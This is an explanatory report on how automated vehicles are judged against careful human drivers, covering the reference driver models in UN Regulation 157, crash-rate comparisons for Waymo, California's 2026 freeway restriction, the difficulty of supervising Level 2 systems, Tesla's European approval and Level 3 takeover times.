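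Performance model 2 describes a driver who anticipates. Researchers at the European Commission proposed it in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) because earlier models either did nothing or braked fully. Defensive drivers often ease off early so that they never have to brake hard. The model uses fuzzy logic to treat a situation as partly unsafe, rather than only safe or unsafe.

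The fuzzy model first checks whether the paths of the two cars may cross. It then calculates two scores between 0 and 1, the first for whether the car is still driving defensively and the second for whether a crash is imminent. While the second score is 0, the model brakes in proportion to the first score, up to a comfortable 4 m/s². When a crash is imminent, it can brake at up to 6 m/s². It therefore never brakes as hard as the fixed-delay model, but it often starts much earlier.

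The Commission researchers found that anticipation greatly reduces the number of unpreventable crashes. They also compared the fuzzy model with three others on real traffic data and judged it the most suitable. But Olleja and colleagues point out that those data came from everyday motorway driving, while the regulation uses the models to judge emergencies.

### A test on 38 near-crashes

Olleja and colleagues tested both models on dangerous cut-ins from a large American study, in which more than 3,000 volunteers drove cars fitted with cameras and sensors. They selected 38 near-crashes on fairly straight roads in which the driver braked and distraction played no part. They reconstructed each one on a computer and removed the driver's reaction, so the car continued at a constant speed. Then they used each model to control the braking.

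| Behaviour of the model | Fixed-delay model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the human driver | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later and avoided a crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake, and no crash followed | 4 | 0 |

When the fixed-delay model braked, it typically did so half a second later than the human driver. All three of its crashes happened when the other car moved sideways fairly fast. To use invented speeds, a car changing lanes at 0.5 m/s moves about 0.6 m during the model's 1.15-second delay, while a car at 1.5 m/s moves about 1.7 m and may already be well inside the model's lane when braking starts. The human drivers in the recordings braked while the other car was still entirely in its own lane in 63% of cases, compared with 35% for the fixed-delay model.

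Markkula and colleagues found the same fault in fixed reaction times for rear-end emergencies. People react faster when the danger is more urgent, but the model cannot reproduce this.

The researchers selected events in which the human drivers had avoided a crash, so a person who reacted as late as the model and crashed would not be in the sample. This probably does not explain the whole difference between the model's three crashes and the human drivers' none, since only 3 of the 685 initial events were crashes. It is also fairer to compare the model's three crashes with the 24 events in which a driver who did nothing would have crashed, because the other 14 could not show whether a model can avoid a crash. The model crashed in 13% of those 24 events.

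The fuzzy model had no crashes and typically braked 0.7 seconds before the human driver. In five events it braked more than 2 seconds earlier, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the model may be too careful. In the Commission's own test on motorway traffic, the model also braked for cars that never left their lane.

However, the near-crashes are limited evidence that the fuzzy model is more cautious than a careful person, because drivers who see a cut-in coming and ease off early rarely have a near-crash, so the sample contains few such cases. Also, 66% of the drivers in the sample were under 35. A model that brakes earlier than they did may still be close to an experienced driver who anticipates well. The model's braking for cars that never left their lane is stronger evidence, because it does not depend on who was in the sample.

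A standard that is too lenient is plainly harmful, but the effect of a strict one is less clear. Suppose a car in the next lane drifts slightly towards the lane line and suddenly cuts in two seconds later. The fuzzy model slows down at the drift and avoids the crash, so the crash counts as preventable, although a careful person might not have reacted to the drift. The automated system must then do better than that person. Many people would accept this, but a developer might meet the requirement by making the vehicle brake at every small drift, which would annoy passengers and surprise the driver behind. The regulation does not require this, because the vehicle can also avoid the crash by steering or by reacting faster than a person when the cut-in begins.

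### Can a company write its own standard?

Waymo has built reference drivers that do not have a fixed reaction time. NIEON (non-impaired, eyes on conflict) uses surprise to model when a sober driver who is watching the danger would react. Olleja and colleagues suggest that regulators consider this approach. The newer ReD (Reference Driver) is the active inference model by Schumann and colleagues, which also chooses between braking and swerving. Waymo uses it to assess how well its cars avoid crashes, and describes it as a benchmark for a careful, competent driver.

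A sober, attentive driver is already better than the average driver, who is sometimes drunk or distracted. But an attentive driver can still be careless, for example by following the car ahead at a gap of 0.7 seconds. Schumann and colleagues tuned their model to match how participants in experiments responded, rather than how the most skilful of them did. The model crashed less often when they let it consider more plans.

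With its published settings, ReD is a good candidate for predicting how ordinary, attentive people respond in those emergencies. To use it as a standard, someone has to decide whether a careful and competent driver should do better than most of the participants did, and data on typical behaviour cannot settle that question.

One objection is that Waymo should not choose the reference driver, because a weaker one makes its cars look better. The company is working with regulators and SAE International on how to use such models, and other researchers can examine the code. But the licence covers only non-commercial use, so a rival developer could not simply use the code to test its own product. Results will also be hard to compare if each company uses a different reference driver.

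The same objection applies to Regulation 157, which gives no reasons for the values in the fixed-delay model. Olleja and colleagues had to look for the background in a document from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association. A public body proposed the fuzzy model, but its own researchers ran the test that favoured it. Olleja and colleagues had some industry funding, including from Volvo Cars for Markkula's work.

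Carmakers have much of the data and expertise, so excluding everyone with an interest in the result would be unrealistic. A better safeguard is for the regulator to fix the reference driver's settings and the test scenarios before it sees how any company's vehicle performs, and for a separate team to check the model against crashes and near-crashes that its developers did not use. The test by Olleja and colleagues shows the value of such a check, since the regulation had included both models before anyone had published one.

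### More than avoiding crashes

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same words as the UN regulation. It requires the government to set safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The wording does not specify how to measure their safety.

In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) argue that simulation tests concentrate too much on collisions. Their example is a car that crosses a busy car park without hitting anything but stops across two parking spaces, which is safe but not competent. Comparing the car with a reference driver that only brakes to avoid crashes would not reveal this failure.

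They propose to list the skills that each kind of traffic situation requires, using sources such as the British Highway Code. An assessor would judge each skill on ten qualities, including anticipation, patience, communication and "roadmanship". If people are directing traffic after a collision, for example, one measure of awareness is how soon the vehicle detects them. One measure of caution is how much time separates the vehicle's path from another road user's. Each measure has its own pass mark, and the results combine into an overall score.

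Reddy and colleagues have not yet tried the method in simulation, and it would be difficult to apply. The pass marks would come from data on optimal driving, so somebody must first decide which drivers are optimal. This raises the original question again, but divides it into smaller questions that may be easier to agree on. An overall score could also hide a serious weakness, such as poor responses to the police, behind good results for parking and lane keeping. A regulator could prevent this by requiring a pass in every essential skill.

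### Crash rates and the California freeway order

Once enough vehicles are on the road, a regulator can count crashes instead of using a modelled driver. Companies must report even minor crashes of automated vehicles to the US government, but many minor crashes between human drivers are never reported to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the reports on driverless vehicles and judged which crashes would have led a reasonable person to call the police. Only 22% of the reported crashes of Level 4 vehicles, including those with a person on board to supervise, definitely or possibly met this standard.

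On this basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. They ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often. The researchers had to judge each case by hand, and some of the mileage data came from Waymo. However, people do not report all the crashes they should, which would make the human rate look lower than it is. The results come from a body that does not build these cars, and are good evidence that they crash less than the average driver.

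These figures do not show how Waymo's cars compare with a careful and competent driver. If such drivers crashed half as often as the average (an invented figure), Waymo's crash rate would still be 36% lower than theirs. If they crashed 80% less often than average, Waymo's rate would be 60% higher. To make the comparison, researchers would need a crash rate for drivers who were sober, attentive and within the law, but police records do not identify the miles people drove this way.

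On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's cars from operating or testing on the state's freeways without a driver, despite their low crash rate. In a statement to KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*), the department called these operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones.

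Walford (2026), in *No Mo' Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving*, traces Waymo's freeway problems to April, when its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs in six incidents. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction. According to Waymo's recall report, the cars either failed to recognise the construction zones or gave priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo stopped its freeway service, recalled 3,871 driving systems and resumed in late July with new software. On 5 November, three cars entered another closure, on Highway 101. The next day, a Waymo car appeared to try to get around police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

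Waymo responded that the encounters on Highway 101 caused no injuries or collisions (MyNewsLA, *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). It also paused freeway trips in its other markets while it reviewed its performance. The company still plans to test on highways with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

The order is compatible with the crash statistics, because a car that drives past construction workers without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash rate, however dangerous the episode was. Waymo began to offer freeway trips to the public only in November 2025, so the IIHS results probably reflect mostly driving on ordinary streets. The cars also share software. When one person misreads a row of cones, the next driver may well read it correctly, but three Waymo cars entered the same closure. A fleet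 with a low average crash rate can still be dangerous in a rare situation that many of its cars will handle in the same wrong way.

The order does not show that Waymo's cars enter construction zones more often than people do, since the DMV's public statements include no human rate. California law does not require that comparison. The DMV issues a permit if it is satisfied that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk of accidents, injury or death, according to a letter from the state's utilities commission (CPUC, 2026). California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new rules in April. According to The Robot Report, they allow the department to limit where, how fast and in what weather a company's vehicles may drive. The department can therefore act on one weakness without taking the whole fleet off the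 road, and Waymo's cars may still drive on other streets.

The models in Regulation 157 would not have revealed this weakness, because they cover only cut-ins, cut-outs and braking cars. Reddy and colleagues' list would have been more useful, since it includes temporary road conditions and responses to emergency vehicles and police officers. The DMV has set similar conditions for a return to the freeways, requiring Waymo to provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations in which it intends them to drive.

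## Can a driver supervise a car that drives itself?

California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways only when nobody sat in the driver's seat. A car with a Level 2 system always has someone in that seat, usually a driver with no special training. The designers of these systems assume that a person with almost nothing to do will keep watching the road, notice when the car is about to make a mistake, and correct it in time.

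A simple formula shows how much depends on this assumption:

crashes per km = (dangerous system errors per km) × (share of errors the driver fails to correct)

Making an automated system more reliable can make the car less safe if the driver stops expecting errors. Suppose a hypothetical system makes a dangerous error every 1,000 km and the driver misses 1 in 100 of them, so the car crashes every 100,000 km. An improved system makes an error only every 10,000 km, but the driver now misses 1 in 5, so the car crashes every 50,000 km. Crashes become twice as frequent because the driver is twenty times as likely to miss each error, which outweighs the tenfold drop in errors.

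### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in chemical plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, and then leave people the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators have to watch a machine that does the job better than they can, and take over when something unusual happens.

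Supervising an automated process is difficult partly because manual skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may control the process like a beginner. Operators also need time to build up a picture of what the process is doing. In the plants Bainbridge described, they might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this. The automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control, so Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously". Bainbridge also pointed out that the most successful systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may require the most operator training.

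A driver can see most dangers directly through the windscreen, which makes a car easier to monitor than a plant. But the driver also has less time to respond. Bainbridge thought that failures that unfold in seconds require a reliable automatic response, and concluded that nobody should build a process if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

### How long can people keep watching?

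Bainbridge based part of the argument on the vigilance research of Norman Mackworth, who in the 1940s asked people to watch a clock hand for an occasional double jump. Even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018) reports a similar decline in a driving simulator, where participants monitored the road for hazards during 40 minutes of automated driving. They detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly as the drive went on, and they found the task demanding and stressful.

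People also tire when they drive manually, so comparing Level 2 automation with manual driving is more informative than studying Level 2 alone. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* summarises a study in which people drove a Volvo, a Tesla, a Nissan and a Cadillac. Their vigilance fell further at Level 2 than in manual driving, and the size of the difference depended on the car.

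Regular breaks would solve only part of the problem. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* measured attention through the brain's electrical responses and found that fatigue reduced attention after a long drive, whether or not the car was automated. Separately, automation reduced attention early in the drive, apparently because the task demanded so little. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, call this state cognitive underload.

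Drivers may react late even when they are alert. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, tested 48 people in a simulated town at 30 mph (48 km/h). About once a minute, a pedestrian or an oncoming car moved towards the participant's path. The researchers had told participants that the automation could not respond to hazards. With the automation on, participants looked at the real hazards about as early as when driving manually. But they began to brake or steer 0.6 to 1 second later, in which time the car travels 9 to 14 m.

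The instruction to keep the automation on as much as possible may have caused some of the delay. Participants may have waited to see whether the pedestrian would step out. Waiting is sometimes harmless, but it leaves the driver less time to brake gently.

### Drivers who looked at the object and hit it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested supervision on real cars in three experiments with 106 drivers, 76 of whom met a conflict that the car did not handle. All six authors worked for Volvo Cars. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed those 76 drives in more detail.

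The participants sat at the wheel of a Volvo on a test track near Gothenburg and followed another car at up to 70 km/h. Unknown to them, a safety driver in the back seat controlled the car, which made the automation seem highly reliable. The researchers had told participants that they must supervise the system and that it might not react to objects in the lane. Participants who looked away too often or for too long received reminders.

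After 30 minutes, the Volvo came over a crest, and a stationary object, either a garbage bag or an inflatable car, appeared about 11 seconds ahead. The vehicle in front soon hid it again, then swerved out of the lane and revealed it about 3 seconds before impact. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning.

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

| Group | Drivers | Crashed |
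|---|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Could take hands off | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Met the inflatable car | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| Met the garbage bag | 46 | 13 (28%) |
| High trust that the car would cope | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Medium trust | 4 | 0 |
| Low trust | 26 | 0 |

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to mistaken expectations. Nearly all the drivers who crashed (95%) said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. None of them braked, and about half never steered. Drivers with high and low trust typically showed surprise at about the same time, around 7.5 seconds before reaching the object. But those with high trust typically began to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for those with low trust. At 70 km/h, that leaves 21 m instead of 37 m.

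This pattern fits the accumulation models of emergency braking. A driver who expects the car to brake is not surprised when the object grows in the windscreen, because that is what happens just before a car brakes. Evidence that something is wrong builds up only when the car fails to brake as expected. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which ACC failed without warning. Drivers using ACC braked later than drivers using conventional cruise control, who knew they had to brake themselves.

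The researchers asked about trust after the event, so a driver who had just hit the object might have reported high trust to explain the crash. The finding about hands is also uncertain, because the groups were so small that the data are consistent with a hands-on rule lowering the crash rate by up to 17 percentage points or raising it by up to 25.

Attention may still be important. The drivers who crashed in the experiment were looking at the road in the last seconds, but 70% of them had given it little attention during the preceding half-hour. Some had also been slow to respond to the reminders. A camera could have identified many of these drivers before the object appeared.

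### Why a failure without warning is different

At Level 3, the driver gets a takeover request, so the main question is how long the driver takes to act on it. At Level 2, the driver may get no signal, and so has to notice the danger, work out that the car will not deal with it, and then act. The drivers on the Swedish track mostly failed at the second step.

Engineers use the term "silent failure" for a system that stops working as intended and gives no sign of it. Pipkorn and colleagues distinguish this from a known limitation, such as an object that the manual describes as undetectable. The distinction matters legally to the manufacturer, but in both cases the driver sees the car continue as normal.

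A better alarm would not remove the problem. The car can warn of an object in the lane only if it detects it, and a car that detects it reliably could also brake. The supervisor is most needed when the car detects nothing unusual and so gives no warning.

The type of failure also affects whether automation helps. Seppelt, Lees and Lee, in *Driver Distraction and Reliance*, had 16 people drive a simulator with and without ACC while answering questions about restaurants. In heavy traffic, the vehicle ahead sometimes braked harder than the ACC could. Participants took about a second longer to brake with ACC on, but the ACC's braking more than made up for this. They had no collisions with ACC on and eight without it. In rain that blinded the sensors, ACC brought no clear benefit.

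This result partly addresses Goodrich and Boer's worry that ACC with stronger brakes encourages drivers to wait. The drivers did wait, but they were still safer in traffic. They chose when to switch ACC on, though, so they may have left it off at the most dangerous moments. One collision happened in traffic while ACC was available but off.

### What crash investigators found

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated a March 2018 crash in which an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automation detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but it kept changing how it classified her and never correctly predicted her path. The operator, whom Uber employed to watch the road, had been looking at a phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

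The NTSB blamed the operator's distraction, Uber's poor oversight, and its failure to guard against complacency. Uber had earlier reduced the crew from two people to one and disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test system was driving. The company had assumed that operators would watch attentively because it was their job.

Five days later, a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's earlier Level 2 system, steered out of its lane in Mountain View, California, and struck the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph (114 km/h). The driver died. The car had detected no hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that the driver was probably distracted by a phone game, and it criticised Tesla's monitoring, which relied on a steering wheel sensor that could not detect where the driver was looking.

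Ford's BlueCruise allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways and uses a camera to check their gaze. In February 2024, a Ford using it hit a stationary car at night in San Antonio, Texas, at more than 70 mph, killing the other driver. In January 2025, the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explained that above 62 mph (100 km/h), Ford's cruise control did not respond to stationary objects detected far ahead, because false detections could make it brake unnecessarily. Ford therefore relied on the driver to spot a dark, stationary car at motorway speed, which is hard even for somebody who is steering.

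These are only three crashes, chosen because they were serious. A larger review of Autopilot crashes, which NHTSA ended in 2024, suggests they are not isolated cases. In 59 of 109 frontal crashes with enough data, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. NHTSA could not count the drivers who saw a similar hazard and avoided it, so the review does not show how often supervision fails.

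Drivers can also be wrong about whether the system is on, an error called mode confusion. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* recounts a 2026 crash involving the American football coach Kyle Shanahan, who had used Tesla's system for years. Shanahan bent down to pick up a phone, believing the system was on, and the car veered into oncoming traffic. The German carmakers' association VDA has examined mode confusion as one of the concerns about hands-free driving.

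### Does partial automation reduce crashes?

Because drivers choose when to use a system, the best way to judge its effect on safety is to compare cars that have it with cars that don't. The IIHS and its sister organisation, which analyses insurance claims, did this for Nissan and BMW cars in 2024. They found no convincing evidence that adding partial automation to features such as automatic emergency braking prevented more crashes. Some Nissans with the system crashed less than those without it, but they also crashed less on roads where drivers would rarely have used it.

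Such comparisons can miss a small benefit. In a hypothetical example, if drivers use the system for 20% of their distance and it prevents 10% of crashes there, total crashes fall by only 2%. The results do not rule out a modest effect in either direction, but they make a large one unlikely for those systems, which were much less capable than the newest ones.

Manufacturers argue from the distance driven with the system on. Tesla's collision rates are the best-known example. The main difficulty is that people take over when driving gets hard. Suppose a system has no effect at all on safety, and drivers cover 100 million km with it available:

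| | Easy driving | Hard driving | Crashes per million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash rate, whoever drives | 1 per million km | 5 per million km | |
| System on | 60 million km | 5 million km | 1.3 |
| System off | 20 million km | 15 million km | 2.7 |

With these invented numbers, the useless system appears to cut crashes by 52%. Tesla's separate figures for different types of road reduce this bias but don't remove it, because every road has easy and hard moments.

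Crash figures also depend on which crashes are counted. Tesla attributes a crash to the system if it was on at any time in the five seconds before impact. NHTSA requires companies to report a crash if the system was on within 30 seconds of impact. If a driver takes control 10 seconds before impact, the crash counts under NHTSA's rule but not under Tesla's. The driver may have stepped in late to try to prevent the crash, or may have made an ordinary driving mistake after taking control.

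Tesla also presents its system as help for people who find driving difficult, calling it "a guardian angel". Carscoops mentions a 72-year-old owner with poor night vision who credits the car with avoiding a pedestrian. The car may well have done so, and a system can prevent crashes if it detects hazards better than its owner does. But such an owner cannot reliably correct the car when it fails to detect a pedestrian. To claim this benefit, Tesla needs a system that does not depend on the owner's eyesight.

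### Which remedies work?

Sensors in the steering wheel are useful against one kind of failure, in which the automation fails silently and the car begins to drift out of its lane. When Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025) tested this failure, drivers with their hands on the wheel first steered after 3.7 seconds on average, and those with their hands off after 8.5 seconds. If a car drifts at 0.2 m/s (an invented speed), it moves 0.7 m in 3.7 seconds and 1.7 m in 8.5 seconds, and 1.7 m is enough to take it into the next lane.

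The Swedish drivers gained no such advantage from holding the wheel, probably because drivers can feel a steering fault through their hands but have to see a garbage bag on the road ahead. A rule that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel therefore protects against drifting better than against obstacles.

Cameras measure something closer to attention. The special issue on driver monitoring includes a test of four algorithms for detecting distraction. They identified the driver's state correctly only about half the time when there was no distraction, and one fell to 30% under heavy distraction. In 2024, the IIHS rated 11 of 14 partial automation systems poor for their safeguards, which include monitoring and warnings. Better cameras can improve these results, but they cannot show whether a driver who is looking at an obstacle understands that the car will hit it.

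In the experiments by Victor and colleagues, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but more than a quarter of the drivers who met the object still crashed. Escalating the reminders may help more. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a study by Llaneras and others in which drivers who ignored visual reminders then had to put their hands on the wheel. These drivers coped better when the car drifted out of its lane without warning.

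A lockout makes the system unavailable for a while after repeated inattention. It gives the driver a reason to take the warnings seriously and takes the automation away from someone who is not supervising it. But none of these experiments isolated its effect on crashes, and it would not have locked out a driver who watched the road but expected the car to brake.

Shared control deals with the problem by giving the driver something to do all the time. In what Wang and colleagues call direct shared control, the automation turns the steering wheel while the driver holds it, so the driver can feel its steering and resist it. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which this worked better than switching between supervision and manual driving, and reduced distraction and workload.

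The driver and the automation can also interfere with each other. If their steering inputs are mixed with a weight of 0.75 for the driver, and the automation steers straight ahead, a driver who needs 4 degrees of steering has to turn the wheel by 5.3 degrees. A controller could yield when the driver resists, but it would have to distinguish a deliberate swerve from a careless movement. Shared control also rules out hands-free driving, which is one of the features customers pay for.

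Shared control has the best rationale of these remedies because it keeps the driver's skills and expectations in use, but the evidence for it comes mainly from tasks such as lane keeping, not from crash records. Victor and colleagues conclude more broadly that a car should either not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge. Automatic emergency braking follows the first principle, since it needs no supervisor.

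### Europe's decision on Tesla

UN Regulation 171 requires driver assistance systems to monitor whether the driver remains engaged. Governments have been extending it in stages to allow more hands-free driving. *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026), a letter to the European Commission from the European safety campaigners ETSC, objected that Tesla's system appeared to go beyond even the next set of amendments. Tesla therefore used Article 39, an EU procedure for new technology that existing rules do not cover.

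The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, granted Tesla a provisional approval in spring 2026. According to RDW's *explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands*, drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be ready to take over immediately. Sensors check drivers' eyes and whether their hands are available. Inattentive drivers receive signals and temporarily lose access to the system if they remain inattentive. ETSC warned in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that an EU approval could bring hands-off driving to cities and rural roads. Those roads have more pedestrians and side turnings, both of which Lee and colleagues used in their test.

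RDW at first said Tesla's system was safer than other driver assistance systems because of its strict monitoring. RDW's later *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* called it "at least as safe". The authority spent more than 3,000 hours on its own tests and examined data from 1.8 million km of European driving with the system. It has not published detailed results, because some of the information is commercially sensitive.

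RDW also reports that nearly 40,000 Teslas had covered about 24 million km in the Netherlands without "any relevant incidents", a term it does not define. That is about 600 km per car, hardly enough for owners to become complacent. The total distance is also too short to reveal much about deaths. At 5 road deaths per billion km, a round number for western Europe, the expected number of deaths over this distance is 0.12. Even if the system made driving five times as deadly, no deaths would still be the most likely result. RDW has asked for monthly instead of yearly reports, which should make the evidence more useful as the distance grows.

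Other countries have responded differently to the Dutch approval. By the end of June, Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania had recognised it, according to ETSC (2026), although the Danish motoring association reported a serious error in the system's behaviour. France and Germany pressed for changes. Tesla tightened the driver monitoring and renamed the system from Full Self-Driving to Tesla Assisted Driving. It also limited drivers to setting the car at most 10% above the speed limit, down from 50%, which lowers the maximum on an 80 km/h road from 120 to 88 km/h.

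Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that France will vote for EU approval on 15 December and has asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system's performance on French roads. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 states, representing 65% of the EU's population. France and Germany together have about a third of that population, so the threshold would be very hard to reach without them. A rejection would invalidate the national approvals. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports that the Commission still requires safety-related changes before the system can be approved across the EU.

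## How much time does a driver need to take back control?

At Level 3, the driver may stop watching the road until the car issues a takeover request. The time budget is the time between this request and the point at which the automation can no longer handle the situation. The takeover time is how long the driver takes after the request to first steer or brake deliberately. In experiments, drivers take just under 3 seconds on average. This average is a poor guide to how long the budget should be, because some drivers take several times as long, and a driver who has started to steer may not yet be driving safely.

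### From the request to stable control

Suppose a car is driving itself at 100 km/h while the person in the driver's seat plays a game on a phone. A crash blocks the lane, and the car issues a takeover request 7 seconds, or 194 m, before it would get there. The driver then has to:

1. notice the request
2. look up and take in the traffic
3. put down the phone and move both hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals
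4. decide whether to brake or change lanes
5. make the first deliberate input
6. correct that first move and steady the car

McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues point out in *Towards computational simulations of behavior during automated driving take-overs* that the second, third and fourth steps overlap. The slowest of them therefore determines when the driver acts. For example, a driver who is eating may know what to do but still have to put the food down before acting.

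The takeover time ends at the fifth step. Researchers usually count an input once the steering wheel has turned more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10% of its travel. If the takeover time is 2.7 seconds, the car covers 75 m in that time, and 4.3 seconds remain for the lane change.

Drivers can take much longer to regain stable control. McDonald and colleagues describe an experiment in which the automation switched itself off once the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds. Drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control and about 40 seconds to steady the car fully. This was closer to a failure without warning than to a takeover request, and a request should help the driver recover sooner.

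### What makes drivers faster or slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) has the largest collection of takeover times, combining 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported average times for 520 experimental conditions, a few of them at Level 2. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. One of the fastest, 0.87 seconds, came from a study in which people only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared. In the slowest condition, the car gave people a 60-second countdown.

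Many of the studies compared two conditions that differed in only one respect, which makes it easier to tell what caused the difference:

| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Request that the driver can anticipate | −0.54 s |
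| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of signal each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of a handheld device is also uncertain. In a statistical model that used all 520 averages, it was only about 0.56 seconds in an urgent situation. Both results support Zhang and colleagues' advice that drivers should not hold a device if they may have to take over urgently. A driver watching the same film on a mounted screen would not have to find a place to put a device down.

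Age had no consistent effect on takeover time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may make up for their slower reflexes by taking over promptly even when there is no hurry.

Takeover time depends partly on the time budget, so it doesn't measure only how fast drivers can take over. Drivers who have plenty of time check the mirrors or adjust their seat first. Zhang and colleagues explain this with Heikki Summala's distinction, originally about braking, between how fast people can react and how fast they think they need to. The takeover time of 19.79 seconds in the countdown study therefore doesn't show that participants needed that long.

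### Takeovers resemble ordinary emergencies

McDonald and colleagues found that drivers respond in takeovers much as they do in manual driving emergencies, but later. In the takeover studies they reviewed, takeover time was about 0.27 seconds longer for each additional second of time budget. For manual drivers in rear-end emergencies, the increase was 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. In both cases, times vary more between drivers when the average is longer.

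An earlier request still leaves the driver more time to complete the manoeuvre. If the time budget rises from 5 to 10 seconds, the driver starts about 1.35 seconds later but has about 3.65 seconds more to finish.

When the time budget is short, drivers more often brake instead of steering, as they do in manual emergencies. In one analysis, takeovers were slowest at about 16 vehicles per kilometre. The researchers suggest that drivers have to look for a gap at that density, whereas in lighter or heavier traffic it is obvious whether they can change lanes.

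If the resemblance holds, engineers could simulate takeovers with existing models of manual driving and add a delay for drivers to return their eyes to the road and their hands to the wheel. McDonald and colleagues consider evidence accumulation models the most promising kind. Two of them, Engström and Markkula, had helped develop that approach. The similar slopes are a good reason to try such models, but they don't show that drivers gather evidence the same way after half an hour of reading as they do when driving manually.

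### Why test drivers are a poor guide

Test drivers on real roads take over faster than most participants in simulators. Favarò and colleagues collected data on 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers testing automated vehicles. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) calculates an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from these data. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, so most of the takeovers must have come from the manufacturers with shorter times.

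A carmaker cannot expect the same from its customers. The manufacturers trained their test drivers and paid them to watch the road and expect mistakes. Test drivers also take over often, whereas a customer may go months without being asked to. At Level 3 the customer may be watching a film, and being able to do so is one of the main reasons to buy such a car.

The differences Zhang and colleagues found give a rough idea of the gap. For a customer who faces a first takeover (1.00 s), could not anticipate it (0.54 s) and is holding a phone (1.33 s), adding these differences to 1.14 seconds gives about 4 seconds. The effects may not add together this simply, and 4 seconds would still be only an average.

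Simulators may err in the other direction, because participants know they cannot get hurt and so may respond more slowly. Only 5 of the 129 studies used real cars, so nobody can say with much confidence how many seconds to add or subtract. Zhang and colleagues think simulators are more reliable for showing what makes drivers respond faster or slower than for measuring exact times.

### What the average hides

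A few drivers take far longer than the rest, so the times do not spread evenly around the average. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, has this shape. Suppose the median takeover time is 2.5 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.5 (invented numbers). For a limit of 7 seconds:

ln(7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ 0.5 = 2.06

About 2% of a bell curve lies more than 2.06 standard deviations above its centre, so 2% of drivers take longer than 7 seconds. If the spread increases to 0.7 and the median stays the same, the average hardly changes but the number of very slow drivers rises sharply:

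| Spread | Average | Over 7 s | Over 8 s | Over 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 s | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 0.7 | 3.2 s | 7.1% | 4.8% | 2.4% |

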